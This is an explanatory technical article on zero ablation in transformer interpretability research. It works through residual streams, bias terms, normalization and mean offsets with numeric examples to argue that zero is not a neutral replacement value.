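# Zero ablation and why zero is not a neutral activation value in transformers

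## Background: what an ablation replaces inside a transformer

Zero ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a neural network does. A researcher sets the part's output to zero, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how much worse the predictions become. A large decline suggests that the predictions depended on that part. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

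The inference has a gap, because later layers still receive a zero from the zeroed part and compute with it. Whether zeroing the part is equivalent to removing it depends on what those layers would otherwise have received and what they do with a zero.

A transformer is the kind of network behind current large language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that followed.

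### The residual stream

At every token position, the model keeps a vector of d numbers, where d is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then updates the vector twice, first with an attention block and then with an MLP block (a small feed-forward network). Each block takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information to one another through it.

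After the last layer, then, the stream at a given position is a plain sum:

h_final = h_0 + A_1(x) + A_2(x) + … + A_n(x)

Here x is the input text, h_0 is the embedding, and each A_c(x) is the output of one component, an attention head or an MLP block. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) bases its analysis on the same sum, so the decomposition is still in use.

To turn the final vector into a prediction, the model normalizes it and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of weights per token in the vocabulary:

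next-token probabilities = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_final))

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula in this form. The scores before the softmax are called logits, and the softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. Because multiplying by a matrix distributes over a sum, the logits also split into one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this split and uses it to measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction. The split is exact only if we treat the normalization as a fixed scaling.

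The sum is a little misleading in one respect. A late component computes its output from a stream that already contains the earlier outputs, so the terms depend on one another. If a researcher replaces A_2(x) with some other vector a, the final stream becomes

h_0 + A_1(x) + a + A′_3(x) + … + A′_n(x)

where the primes mark outputs that the model has recomputed from the altered stream. The replacement has a direct effect, the difference a − A_2(x), and an indirect one through everything downstream.

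### Attention heads

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's computation in three steps:

v_j = W_V h_j

r_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

out_i = W_O r_i

The head first computes a value vector v_j for each position j. This vector is usually much shorter than the residual stream vector, commonly 64 or 128 numbers. At position i, the head then averages the value vectors of that position and all earlier ones, weighted by the attention weights α_ij. Finally, the output matrix W_O maps the average back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at position i.

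The attention weights come from a separate calculation. The head forms a query q_i = W_Q h_i and a key k_j = W_K h_j, and sets

α_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_head)

where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so r_i is a true weighted average.

Most code stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the outputs. Each head therefore has its own term in the sum, which makes it possible to ablate a single head.

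The effect of zeroing part of a head depends on which quantity is set to zero. Zeroing out_i has the same effect as zeroing r_i, because W_O times a zero vector is a zero vector. But zeroing the scores q_i · k_j that go into the softmax would make all the weights equal, and the head would output a plain average over all the positions it can attend to. In the literature, zero-ablating a head nearly always means zeroing its output.

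### MLP neurons and bias terms

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix:

n = g(W_in h + b_in)

out = W_out n + b_out = Σ_u n_u w_u + b_out

Each number n_u is the activation of one neuron, and w_u, a column of W_out, is the direction that neuron writes to in the residual stream. The block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A common choice of g is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GELU is a smoothed version that can output slightly negative values. Ferrando and colleagues relay an interpretation of the formula in which the weights into a neuron detect a pattern and n_u controls how strongly the block adds w_u to the stream. Zero-ablating neuron u deletes the term n_u w_u.

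The vectors b_in and b_out are biases, learned constants that the model adds regardless of the input. With ReLU, a neuron is active only when its weighted input exceeds −b_in, so the bias sets the neuron's threshold. Anything else that adds a constant to h also moves the threshold, so researchers sometimes speak of a neuron's effective bias.

Attention layers can also have biases, though many recent models omit them. Ferrando and colleagues leave bias terms out of their formulas, and name Llama, PaLM and OLMo as models that exclude them. Elhage and colleagues leave them out because a network without biases can reproduce one that has them if one dimension of its residual stream always equals one. Any weight applied to that dimension then acts as a bias. A model whose published formulas have no bias terms may therefore still add constants to its activations.

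### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Before an attention layer or MLP block uses the residual stream, modern transformers rescale it. (The h in the formulas for heads and neurons is really this rescaled vector.) The older of the two common recipes is LayerNorm. Writing h_p for the p-th number in the vector h,

m = (1/d) Σ_p h_p

S = √( (1/d) Σ_p (h_p − m)² )

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m) / S + β

It subtracts the average m of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation S, multiplies each number by its own learned gain (γ; the symbol ⊙ means entry by entry) and adds a learned bias β. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, keeps only the division and the gain:

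S = √( (1/d) Σ_p h_p² )

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / S

With every gain equal to one and no bias, LayerNorm converts the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) to (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) by subtracting the mean, 4, and dividing by √5, about 2.24. RMSNorm only divides by √21, about 4.58, which gives (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). If the four numbers had averaged zero, the two results would have been identical. Zhang and Sennrich reported that RMSNorm achieved comparable accuracy with 7% to 64% less running time across the models they tried, and language models such as Llama 2 adopted it. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), RMSNorm differs from LayerNorm only in having no mean subtraction and no learnable bias.

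In both recipes, S is the normalization scale. Elhage and colleagues observe that the rest of LayerNorm applies the same operation to every input, so one can fold it into the next layer's weights. The division by S can't be folded in because the model computes S afresh from the whole stream at each position, and the stream includes the output of every earlier component, ablated or not.

### Replacing an activation

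An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on a given input: a neuron's n_u, a head's output, the output of a whole MLP block. To ablate a component A, a researcher runs the model M on input x as usual up to the point where it computes A(x), discards that value, puts a chosen value a in its place, and lets the model finish. The notation comes from the theory of causal inference:

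M(x; do(A = a))

The "do" in do(A = a) means setting A to a directly, rather than searching for inputs on which A happens to equal a. Those inputs would differ from the original in many other ways, while do(A = a) leaves the input and everything the model computed before A unchanged.

The ablation loss is the rise in average loss when a component is ablated. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) scores the ablated model against the intact model's predictions, while many other studies score it against the correct next token or count right answers.

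Four choices of a are common. To compare them, suppose a neuron takes the values 3, 4, 5 and 8 on four equally likely inputs, and a researcher ablates it on the input where its value is 8. In the formulas, X and X′ are inputs drawn independently from a stated set D, E is the average over these draws, and L is the loss.

| Ablation | Replacement value | In the small case |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | 0 |
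| Mean | a = μ = E[A(X′)] | 5 |
| Resample | a = A(X′), one random draw | 3, 4, 5 or 8, each with probability 1/4 |
| Optimal | a = the constant c that minimizes E[L(M(X; do(A = c)), M(X))] | depends on the rest of the model |

The last entry cannot be computed from the four activations alone, because it depends on how each candidate constant affects later layers. Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation to distinguish the performance drop caused by losing a component's information from the drop caused by giving later layers misleading input. They find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

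Li and Janson call all four methods total ablation because the replacement is statistically independent of the model's input. Other methods are partial. Adding random noise to A(x) leaves a trace of the original value. Counterfactual ablation takes the activation from a near-copy of the prompt, for example one with the names changed, so the replacement still reflects most of the original text.

Mean and resample ablation also depend on the set D, so a component's mean activation is defined only once D is specified. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods delete only the information that varies across the set and preserve whatever is constant. If every prompt in D is an English sentence about two people in a shop, the average activation still reflects those shared features. This is an advantage for someone studying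 how the model picks the right name.

### How zero became the usual choice

Zeroing entered transformer research largely through pruning, which means cutting parts out of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask ξ, equal to 1 in the intact model, and set ξ to 0 to remove a head. They tested the 96 heads in the encoder (the part that processes the source sentence) of an English-to-French translation model. Only 8 made a statistically significant difference to the translation score when removed alone, and removing 4 of those raised the score. When they removed many heads together, in order of estimated importance, they could cut about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of those in BERT, a language model from 2018, with no noticeable harm. Voita, Talbot and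 colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained gates to select which heads to remove from a translation model. Removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, the standard translation score, by 0.15 points.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Michel and colleagues with introducing the method for attention heads. Li and Janson's list of studies that zeroed internal components contains two others from 2019, so several groups probably had the idea at around the same time. Zeroing is exactly right for pruning, because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream, which is equivalent to adding a zero vector. Interpretability researchers, however, usually want to know what a head contributes to a network that was trained with it and still has it. They adopted the technique from pruning without much change.

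*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) probably did the most to bring ablation to transformers. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. Olsson and colleagues tested whether these heads account for in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. They zeroed heads one at a time in small models at successive stages of training, running more than 50,000 ablations in all, and loosely compared the procedure to a genetic knockout, in which a biologist disables a gene to learn its function. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

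"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" distinguishes two ways to ablate an attention head. A full ablation replaces the head's output with a zero vector and lets everything downstream change. A pattern-preserving ablation first runs the intact model and records all its attention weights, then runs it again with the head zeroed and every other head forced to use the recorded weights. The paper's main results use the second version. In an attention-only model with fixed attention weights, the rest of the computation is linear apart from the normalization, so zeroing a head just subtracts its terms from the logits.

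MLP blocks break this linearity. In a footnote in the same work, Olsson and colleagues warned that even a head with no meaningful role could cause damage when ablated. Its loss might alter the typical inputs to an MLP layer, which would move the neurons' effective biases and stop some neurons from working properly. Partly for this reason, they considered their evidence weaker for models with MLP blocks.

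Zero ablation is still widely used. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing the outputs of all induction heads reduced newer models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on a synthetic sequence task, while zeroing an equal number of other heads had little effect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed whole groups of heads, MLP blocks and neurons in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. They describe zero ablation as one of several methods in the literature, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation.

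Part of zero's appeal is surely convenience. It needs no reference set of inputs and no preliminary run to collect averages, and it is the same for every component. Miller and colleagues call it the simplest choice, but they also repeat an objection from Wang and colleagues, who in 2023 traced how the small language model GPT-2 picks out a name in a sentence. The objection is that zero is arbitrary, because nothing about the network's behaviour singles it out.

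### Five meanings of "neutral"

"Arbitrary" is only one of the complaints against zero, and its defenders do not all have the same virtue in mind either. A replacement value could be neutral in at least five senses:

1. It carries no information about the input.
2. It does not depend on how the network is written down, so that two ways of writing the same computation give the same value.
3. It is typical of the component, close to values the component takes on ordinary inputs.
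4. It adds no effect of its own beyond the loss of the component's information.
5. It is the component's resting state, the value the component takes when the input contains nothing for it to respond to.

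## Why the position of zero depends on how the network is written

Zero carries no information about the input, but neither does any other constant, and Li and Janson's definition of total ablation allows 5 or −17 as readily as 0. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, so an ablation always has to put some value in its place. People prefer zero because it looks like the absence of a contribution, but where zero lies relative to the component's ordinary values depends partly on how the network is written. Two networks can produce the same output on every input and still give different results when a researcher zeroes the same component in both.

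### The rewriting argument

Suppose a later layer takes in an activation h and computes Wh + b. Pick any constant vector c and edit the network in two places, so that the component outputs h + c and the later layer's bias is b − Wc. The layer now computes

W(h + c) + (b − Wc) = Wh + b

which is what it computed before. The argument against zero then runs as follows.

1. The later layer uses the activation only through Wh + b.
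2. Adding c to the activation and subtracting Wc from the bias leaves every output of the intact network as it was.
3. Zeroing the activation gives b in the original network and b − Wc in the edited one, and these differ unless Wc = 0.
4. A component's importance should not change if neither the network's function nor the way the component responds to its input has changed.
5. So the ablation loss from zeroing does not measure importance alone. It also depends on how someone wrote the network down.

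The edit moves the average activation from μ to μ + c, but the result of mean ablation stays the same because W(μ + c) + (b − Wc) = Wμ + b.

For example, suppose W = 2, b = 1, and h is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. With c = −5, the activation becomes −1 or 1, and the bias becomes 1 − 2·(−5) = 11.

| | Original version | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 or 6 | −1 or 1 |
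| Output of the intact network | 9 or 13 | 9 or 13 |
| Output with the activation zeroed | 1 | 11 |
| Output with the activation at its mean | 11 | 11 |
| Output with a resampled activation | 9 or 13 | 9 or 13 |

A researcher using the original version would see the output fall far below its normal range and might conclude that the component matters a great deal. With the edited version, the researcher would see the output move to halfway between its two normal values.

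Zeroing h + c is the same as setting h to −c, so the right choice of c makes zero ablation equivalent to replacing h with any given constant. Choosing c = −μ turns zero ablation into mean ablation, which is why the edited version gives 11 in both rows. Another choice turns it into optimal ablation. Optimal ablation has the same loss in every version, because the search covers all constants and the best one shifts by c.

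Zero keeps its position under many edits that leave a network's function unchanged. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule: if the activation becomes Ah + c for some invertible matrix A, the next layer's weights become WA⁻¹ and its bias becomes b − WA⁻¹c. When c is zero, the bias and the origin don't change, so rotating or rescaling the activations has no effect on zero ablation. Of these edits, only shifts, where c is nonzero, affect it. Some other popular measures change even without a shift. In an experiment on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied an invertible linear map that left the predictions identical but changed about 28% of nearest neighbours among the activations. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that rescaling can produce any ranking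 of a network's components by raw gradient size.

Two models can behave identically even if their activations differ by a shift. Under standard technical assumptions, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant) connects the final-layer activations of any two models that behave identically. The constant, which is the shift, can take any value.

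Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found the same problem in image classifiers. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* examined methods that score how much each pixel contributed to a classification. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. The networks differed only in their first-layer biases, by exactly the correction above. Both were 98.3% accurate and gave the same answers, but methods that measured each pixel from zero produced different maps of these scores for the two networks. One method that used a black image as its reference, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, gave matching maps, but failed to do so when the researchers added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift. A method that took its reference from the covariance of the data gave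 matching maps in both cases. Mean ablation is similarly robust because its reference value comes from the data and shifts with them.

### Value biases in attention heads

Attention heads contain a real instance of the shift. GPT-2 and a number of later models add a bias b_V to every value vector, so that v_j = W_V h_j + b_V. The head averages these vectors with weights that sum to one, and the average of a constant is the constant:

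r_i = Σ_j α_ij (W_V h_j + b_V) = Σ_j α_ij W_V h_j + b_V

*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) gives this derivation. After the output matrix is applied, the head's contribution to the residual stream includes the fixed vector W_O b_V on every input, whichever tokens the head attends to. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026), which traces predictions back to the tokens they came from, therefore credits this term to no token.

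An attention layer can also have an output bias b_O, which it adds once, after summing its heads. Nothing in the intact model depends on whether the constant sits in the heads or in the layer, so one can set every b_V to zero and use

b_O(new) = b_O + Σ_heads W_O b_V

*BEFT* (2025), which concerns fine-tuning a model through its bias terms alone, derives the same equivalence between the two kinds of bias.

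This example uses a layer with one head, where every quantity is a single number. The head attends to two tokens with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their values before the bias are 1 and −1, so the weighted average is 0.4. With b_V = 3, W_O = 2 and b_O = 1, the head writes 2 × (0.4 + 3) = 6.8 and the layer's total is 7.8. Moving the value bias into the output bias changes b_V to 0 and b_O to 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The head then writes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the total is still 7.8. Zeroing the head leaves 1 before the move and 7 after it, a difference of W_O b_V = 6, using the original b_V.

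If the researcher zeroes the whole layer's output, including b_O, the two versions agree again because the constant disappears from both. They differ only when an ablation removes one of the places that could hold the constant and leaves the other.

This matters even for pruning, where zeroing a head is equivalent to deleting it. If an engineer folds the value biases into b_O before deleting the head, the pruned network is just as small but keeps the constant that the head supplied.

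### What TransformerLens does by default

TransformerLens is a widely used library for inspecting and altering activations. For years, its standard way of loading a model also rewrote the model. The *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation lists four rewrites that `from_pretrained` applies by default. All four preserve the intact model's next-token probabilities, but they differ in how they affect what a zero activation represents.

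| Default rewrite | What it does | Zero ablation it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Folding value biases | Moves each head's W_O b_V into the layer's b_O | Zeroing a single head |
| Folding LayerNorm | Moves the gain γ and bias β into the next layer's weights and bias | Zeroing a layer's normalized input |
| Centring writing weights | Removes the average of the d entries from whatever a component writes | None, because LayerNorm subtracts that average anyway |
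| Centring the unembedding | Removes an amount common to all logits | None, because the softmax ignores it |

The LayerNorm row works like the value-bias row. Before folding, a layer that receives a zeroed input outputs its bias b. After folding, it outputs its new bias, b + Wβ. In an attention layer, LayerNorm folding also adds W_V β to each head's value bias, or creates a value bias if the model had none. Value-bias folding then moves the result into b_O.

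TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends centring for studying the length of residual stream vectors, because it gives the stream "a meaningful zero". Centring is easy to misread here, because it removes the average over the d entries of one vector, whereas mean ablation uses an average over inputs. A head that writes (10, −10) on every input is already centred, but its mean activation is still (10, −10).

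The default has recently changed. In April, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge, a new way of loading models that keeps the original weights. Users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The library's migration guide calls this the biggest behavioural change in the release. The announcement says that the new path skips LayerNorm folding and the two kinds of centring. It does not mention that the path also skips value-bias folding, the only one of the four steps that on its own alters the result of zeroing a head.

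The same zero-ablation script can therefore measure two different things on GPT-2. Zeroing a head leaves its constant in the model under the old default but removes it under the new one. Mean ablation would give the same result under both defaults, as would zeroing a head in a model with neither value biases nor LayerNorm biases. For any other model, a paper that reports zeroed heads should state how the model was loaded.

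### Before or after a bias, a nonlinearity or a softmax

"Zeroing a component" can also mean setting a value to zero at different points in the component's computation. For example, suppose an MLP neuron has a ReLU and a bias of 2. If a researcher zeroes the weighted input before the model adds the bias, the neuron outputs ReLU(0 + 2) = 2. If the researcher zeroes the value after the bias or after the ReLU, the neuron outputs 0. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022), a work on pruning image networks, similarly notes that ReLU and GELU map zero to zero, while a step with a bias does so only if the bias is also zero.

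The effect of zeroing a head's weights also depends on which matrix is zeroed. If W_V is all zeros, the head still writes W_O b_V at every position, but if W_O is all zeros, it writes nothing.

Mean ablation does no better at a nonlinearity, where the result depends on whether the input or the output is replaced. If the input to a ReLU is −2 on half of the texts and 4 on the rest, replacing the input with its mean of 1 produces an output of 1, but the mean output is 2. Only resampling gives the same result on both sides, because the ReLU maps an input taken from another text to the same output it produced on that text. The advantage of the mean over zero therefore holds only for linear steps with constants added.

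In attention, the effect of setting a score to zero can depend on where zero lies relative to the other scores. Suppose a head's scores for three tokens are 5, 4 and 4. The softmax gives them weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 give the same weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Setting the first score to zero gives that token a weight of 0.009 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

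In real models, a bias on the key vectors can produce this kind of shift. It adds the same amount to every score at a given position, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* shows that it is redundant for this reason. Zeroing a single score would still give different results with and without the bias, even though the bias has no effect on the intact model. Zeroing the weight after the softmax avoids that problem, but the remaining weights then sum to 0.42 instead of 1, so the head loses 58% of its value bias along with the information from the token.

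### Before or after the heads are mixed

The output matrix W_O combines the results of all the heads in a layer, so each number in the layer's output can depend on every head. Suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and W_O maps these to their sum and difference, (4, 2). Zeroing the first head's result before the mixing gives (1, −1), while zeroing the first number after the mixing gives (0, 2), which differs from the output with either one of the heads removed.

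Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing existing ablation code. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's final output. Huang compared this with the correct procedure, which zeroes the head's slice of the input to W_O, on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In the copying task, each prompt listed four common words and a full stop, then repeated the first three words, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct word.

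Across the heads, the two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two procedures had none of their five most important heads in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. The faulty code has a bug and does not represent an alternative convention, but it runs without errors and returns a ranking that looks normal.

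The corrected procedure still has the value-bias problem. Huang used the standard Hugging Face implementation of GPT-2, in which the value biases sit inside the heads, so zeroing the input to W_O removes each head's constant as well as its information. In the correct ranking, the top five heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (units of natural log-probability) on prompts not used to select them, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. An unknown share of that effect could come from the lost constants. Huang acknowledges that head outputs were never exactly zero during training, and that mean ablation, which the study did not run, would have been a natural check.

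### Does training settle the question?

One reply to the rewriting argument is that training produced one particular set of weights, with its biases in particular places, and an ablation should use those weights rather than an edited network that nobody trained. This reply has some merit, because equivalent versions of a network train differently. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that even a rescaling that preserves the network's function changes how a gradient step affects that function. Initialization and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) also favour some versions over others.

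Weight decay can select one of the equivalent versions of the network, but the selection has little to do with what a neutral replacement would be. Suppose a head and its layer together have to supply a constant of 10, and W_O = 2, so that b_O + 2b_V = 10. Weight decay penalizes b_O² + b_V², which is smallest at b_O = 2 and b_V = 4, so the head supplies 8 of the 10. If W_O were 0.5, the minimum would be at b_O = 8 and b_V = 4, and the head would supply only 2. How much of the constant is lost when the head is zeroed therefore depends on the size of the output matrix. Many training recipes exempt biases from weight decay, in which case it doesn't select a version at all.

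Zero can be an ordinary output for some units. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs exactly zero whenever it is inactive, so later layers receive that value often during training. But this does not apply to attention heads.

A stronger objection is that the argument also applies to mean ablation, whose results depend on how the network is written. If any edit that preserves the network's function is allowed, one could add a term f(x), which varies with the input, to one component's output and subtract it from another's. The network's predictions would stay the same, but the results of mean ablation would change.

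That is correct, which is why the fourth premise mentions how a component responds to its input. Moving f(x) changes which component computes what, while moving a constant leaves each head attending to the same things and varying with the text in the same way. Someone who considers a fixed constant part of what a head does will reject the premise, and can sensibly zero the head in its trained form. But most ablation studies are meant to find which component processes some piece of information, and a constant doesn't process information.

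### Networks without biases

The edit requires a bias to which −Wc can be added, and many recent models have no biases. A strictly bias-free network cannot be rewritten in the shifted form without changing its architecture, and the linear edits that remain all map zero to zero.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) doubled the residual stream of the open model Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards and compensated elsewhere. No logit changed by more than 0.000014, which is rounding error, but the compensation required a multiplier that ordinary transformers lack. The paper acknowledges that this changes the architecture, but maintains that its argument only requires the function to be identical. A defender of the rewriting argument can say the same about adding a bias, which software does routinely. For example, the decoders in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* all have an output bias of zero,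 so folding their value biases into it would give the layers a nonzero output bias that they did not get from training.

Still, the objection is partly right, because within a bias-free architecture the position of zero doesn't depend on notation. But zero may be atypical of a component's output or harmful to later layers, since a network can produce constants without any bias parameters.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a likely case. In a small transformer trained to continue number sequences, the first-layer heads seemed to contribute almost nothing directly to the answer. Replacing their output with its average over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the weights of one head suggested that it mostly added a fixed direction to the residual stream. The paper cites a warning from the interpretability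 researcher Neel Nanda that if a head always adds 100 to the stream, zeroing it could badly damage the model even though the head's output doesn't depend on the input.

### Shifts and normalization

The last objection concerns the first premise. Transformer layers normalize the residual stream before applying Wh + b, and a bias generally cannot undo a shift made before normalization.

With RMSNorm, the vectors (1, −1) and (3, −3) both normalize to (1, −1), so the next layer receives the same input for each. Adding (2, 0) to both gives (3, −1) and (5, −3), which normalize to (1.34, −0.45) and (1.21, −0.73). The next layer now receives different inputs, and subtracting one fixed vector from both cannot make them equal again. LayerNorm does remove shifts that add the same number to every entry, which makes centring possible. Nonlinear functions impose the same limit inside an MLP block. *Training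 Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) uses the bias-moving trick to set all the biases in a network's middle layer to zero, and notes that the trick works there because the neurons apply no nonlinear function.

So the rewriting argument does not show that the origin of the whole residual stream is arbitrary, but it does apply to the components that researchers usually ablate. Moving a value bias from a head to its layer moves W_O b_V from one term of the sum to another, leaving the sum that reaches the normalization unchanged. Similarly, for an MLP neuron, adding c to n_u after the nonlinearity and subtracting c·w_u from b_out cancel exactly. Neither change shifts the intact stream, so the normalization introduces no distortion.

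## Nonzero means: the constant that zero ablation removes

A component can hold a constant that zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. The rewriting argument doesn't establish how large these constants are in trained transformers, and their measured sizes vary widely between activations. In a typical entry of the residual stream, the constant is about as large as the ordinary variation around it, or smaller, but in a few entries of some models it is almost ninety times larger than that variation.

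### Splitting an activation in two

Write a component's activation on input x as

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the mean offset, the average activation over a set of inputs D, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on input x. Only δ(x) can carry information about x, because μ is the same for every input. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation also removes μ.

If a later layer computes Wa + b, its output is

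- Wδ(x) + (Wμ + b) in the intact model,
- Wμ + b after mean ablation,
- b after zero ablation.

The layer's effective bias is therefore Wμ + b, even if the code labels only b as the bias. Training adjusted b and all later weights while Wμ was present, so zeroing the component removes Wμ from the effective bias along with the signal.

The average squared activation splits in the same way, into μ² plus the variance of δ. The neuron with values 3, 4, 5 and 8 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 3.5, so its average square is 25 + 3.5 = 28.5. Zeroing the neuron changes its activation by 28.5 in mean square, and 88% of that comes from the constant. Mean ablation changes it by 3.5. Resampling changes it by 7, because it replaces the deviation with an independent one of the same variance.

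Removing this constant can reverse a ranking of components. Suppose neuron A takes the values 9.9 and 10.1, neuron B takes −2 and 2, and later layers read both with the same weights. Zeroing changes A by 100.01 in mean square and B by 4, so A looks far more important. Mean ablation changes A by 0.01 and B by 4. A's output hardly depends on the input, and nearly everything that zeroing removed from it was a constant.

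### Where offsets come from

Some offsets come from explicit biases, such as the value bias, which adds W_O b_V to a head's output on every input. Others come from the activation function. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so any ReLU neuron that is ever active has a positive mean. GELU can output negative numbers, but none below about −0.17.

Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, calculated these means for inputs that follow a normal distribution centred on zero. GELU is g(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the input has variance σ², the integral works out to

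E[g(z)] = σ² / √(2π(1 + σ²))

Peng and colleagues set σ² to 1/3, the value that LayerNorm and their random initial weights produce. The mean output is then 0.115 for GELU, 0.230 for ReLU, 0.077 for SiLU (a similar smooth function, also called Swish) and zero for tanh, which is symmetric. With a standard normal input (σ² = 1), GELU's output has a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.59.

For one neuron, zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, which is unremarkable. The problem arises when a researcher zeroes many neurons together. Suppose a later layer sums 100 independent GELU neurons, each with a weight of 1.

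| | One neuron | Sum of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.28 | 28.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | 5.9 |
| Distance from zero to the mean, in standard deviations | 0.48 | 4.8 |

The total offset grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the spread of the sum grows only with the square root of that number, because independent variations partly cancel. Zeroing all 100 neurons shifts the sum by about 28, against a normal spread of about 6. The intact model would produce a sum that low on roughly one in a million inputs.

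If the sum feeds a ReLU neuron with a bias of −25, that neuron is active on about 70% of inputs. Zeroing the 100 neurons switches it off on every input, which is the kind of damage to MLP neurons that Olsson and colleagues warned about. Mean ablation instead fixes its output at 28.2 − 25 = 3.2.

Equal weights and independent neurons make this close to a worst case. If half the weights were −1, the offsets would cancel. With random signs, the offsets would typically sum to about 2.8 in magnitude, which is less than the standard deviation of 5.9. Correlated neurons also weaken the effect, because their variations cancel less. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair would raise the standard deviation of the sum from 5.9 to about 19, and zero would be only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Trained weights are neither equal nor random, so the size of the shift in a real layer has to be measured.

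Models don't seem to need these particular offsets during training. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small with and without a step that subtracts the average over a layer's neurons from each neuron's activation. This average is taken separately for each input, so individual neurons could still have nonzero means across inputs. The version with the subtraction reached a loss about 0.01 lower. But when a model trains with offsets, its later weights adapt to them, so this result doesn't show that the offsets can be removed after training without harm.

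### Gated units without biases

Most recent language models use gated MLP units, which multiply two numbers together:

u = g(p) · q, with p = w_gate · h and q = w_up · h

The function g is usually SiLU, which multiplies p by sigmoid(p), a number between 0 and 1. Although g(p) is mostly positive, q can have either sign, so the product can too. If q averages zero and is independent of p, then

E[g(p) · q] = E[g(p)] · E[q] = 0

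and the unit has no mean offset. Zero ablation and mean ablation are then the same operation.

The first of these assumptions can fail because the normalized stream has a mean of its own. Without a bias, q averages zero only if w_up is perpendicular to that mean. The second can fail because p and q come from the same vector h. Suppose both are standard normal with correlation ρ. We can write q as ρp plus a part that is independent of p and averages zero, which gives

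E[g(p) · q] = ρ · E[p · g(p)] = ρ · E[p² · sigmoid(p)] = ρ/2

The last step works because sigmoid(p) and sigmoid(−p) add up to 1, so multiplying p² by sigmoid(p) halves its average. A correlation of 0.1 gives an offset of 0.05, and a correlation of 1 gives 0.5, which is larger than the offset of an ordinary GELU neuron.

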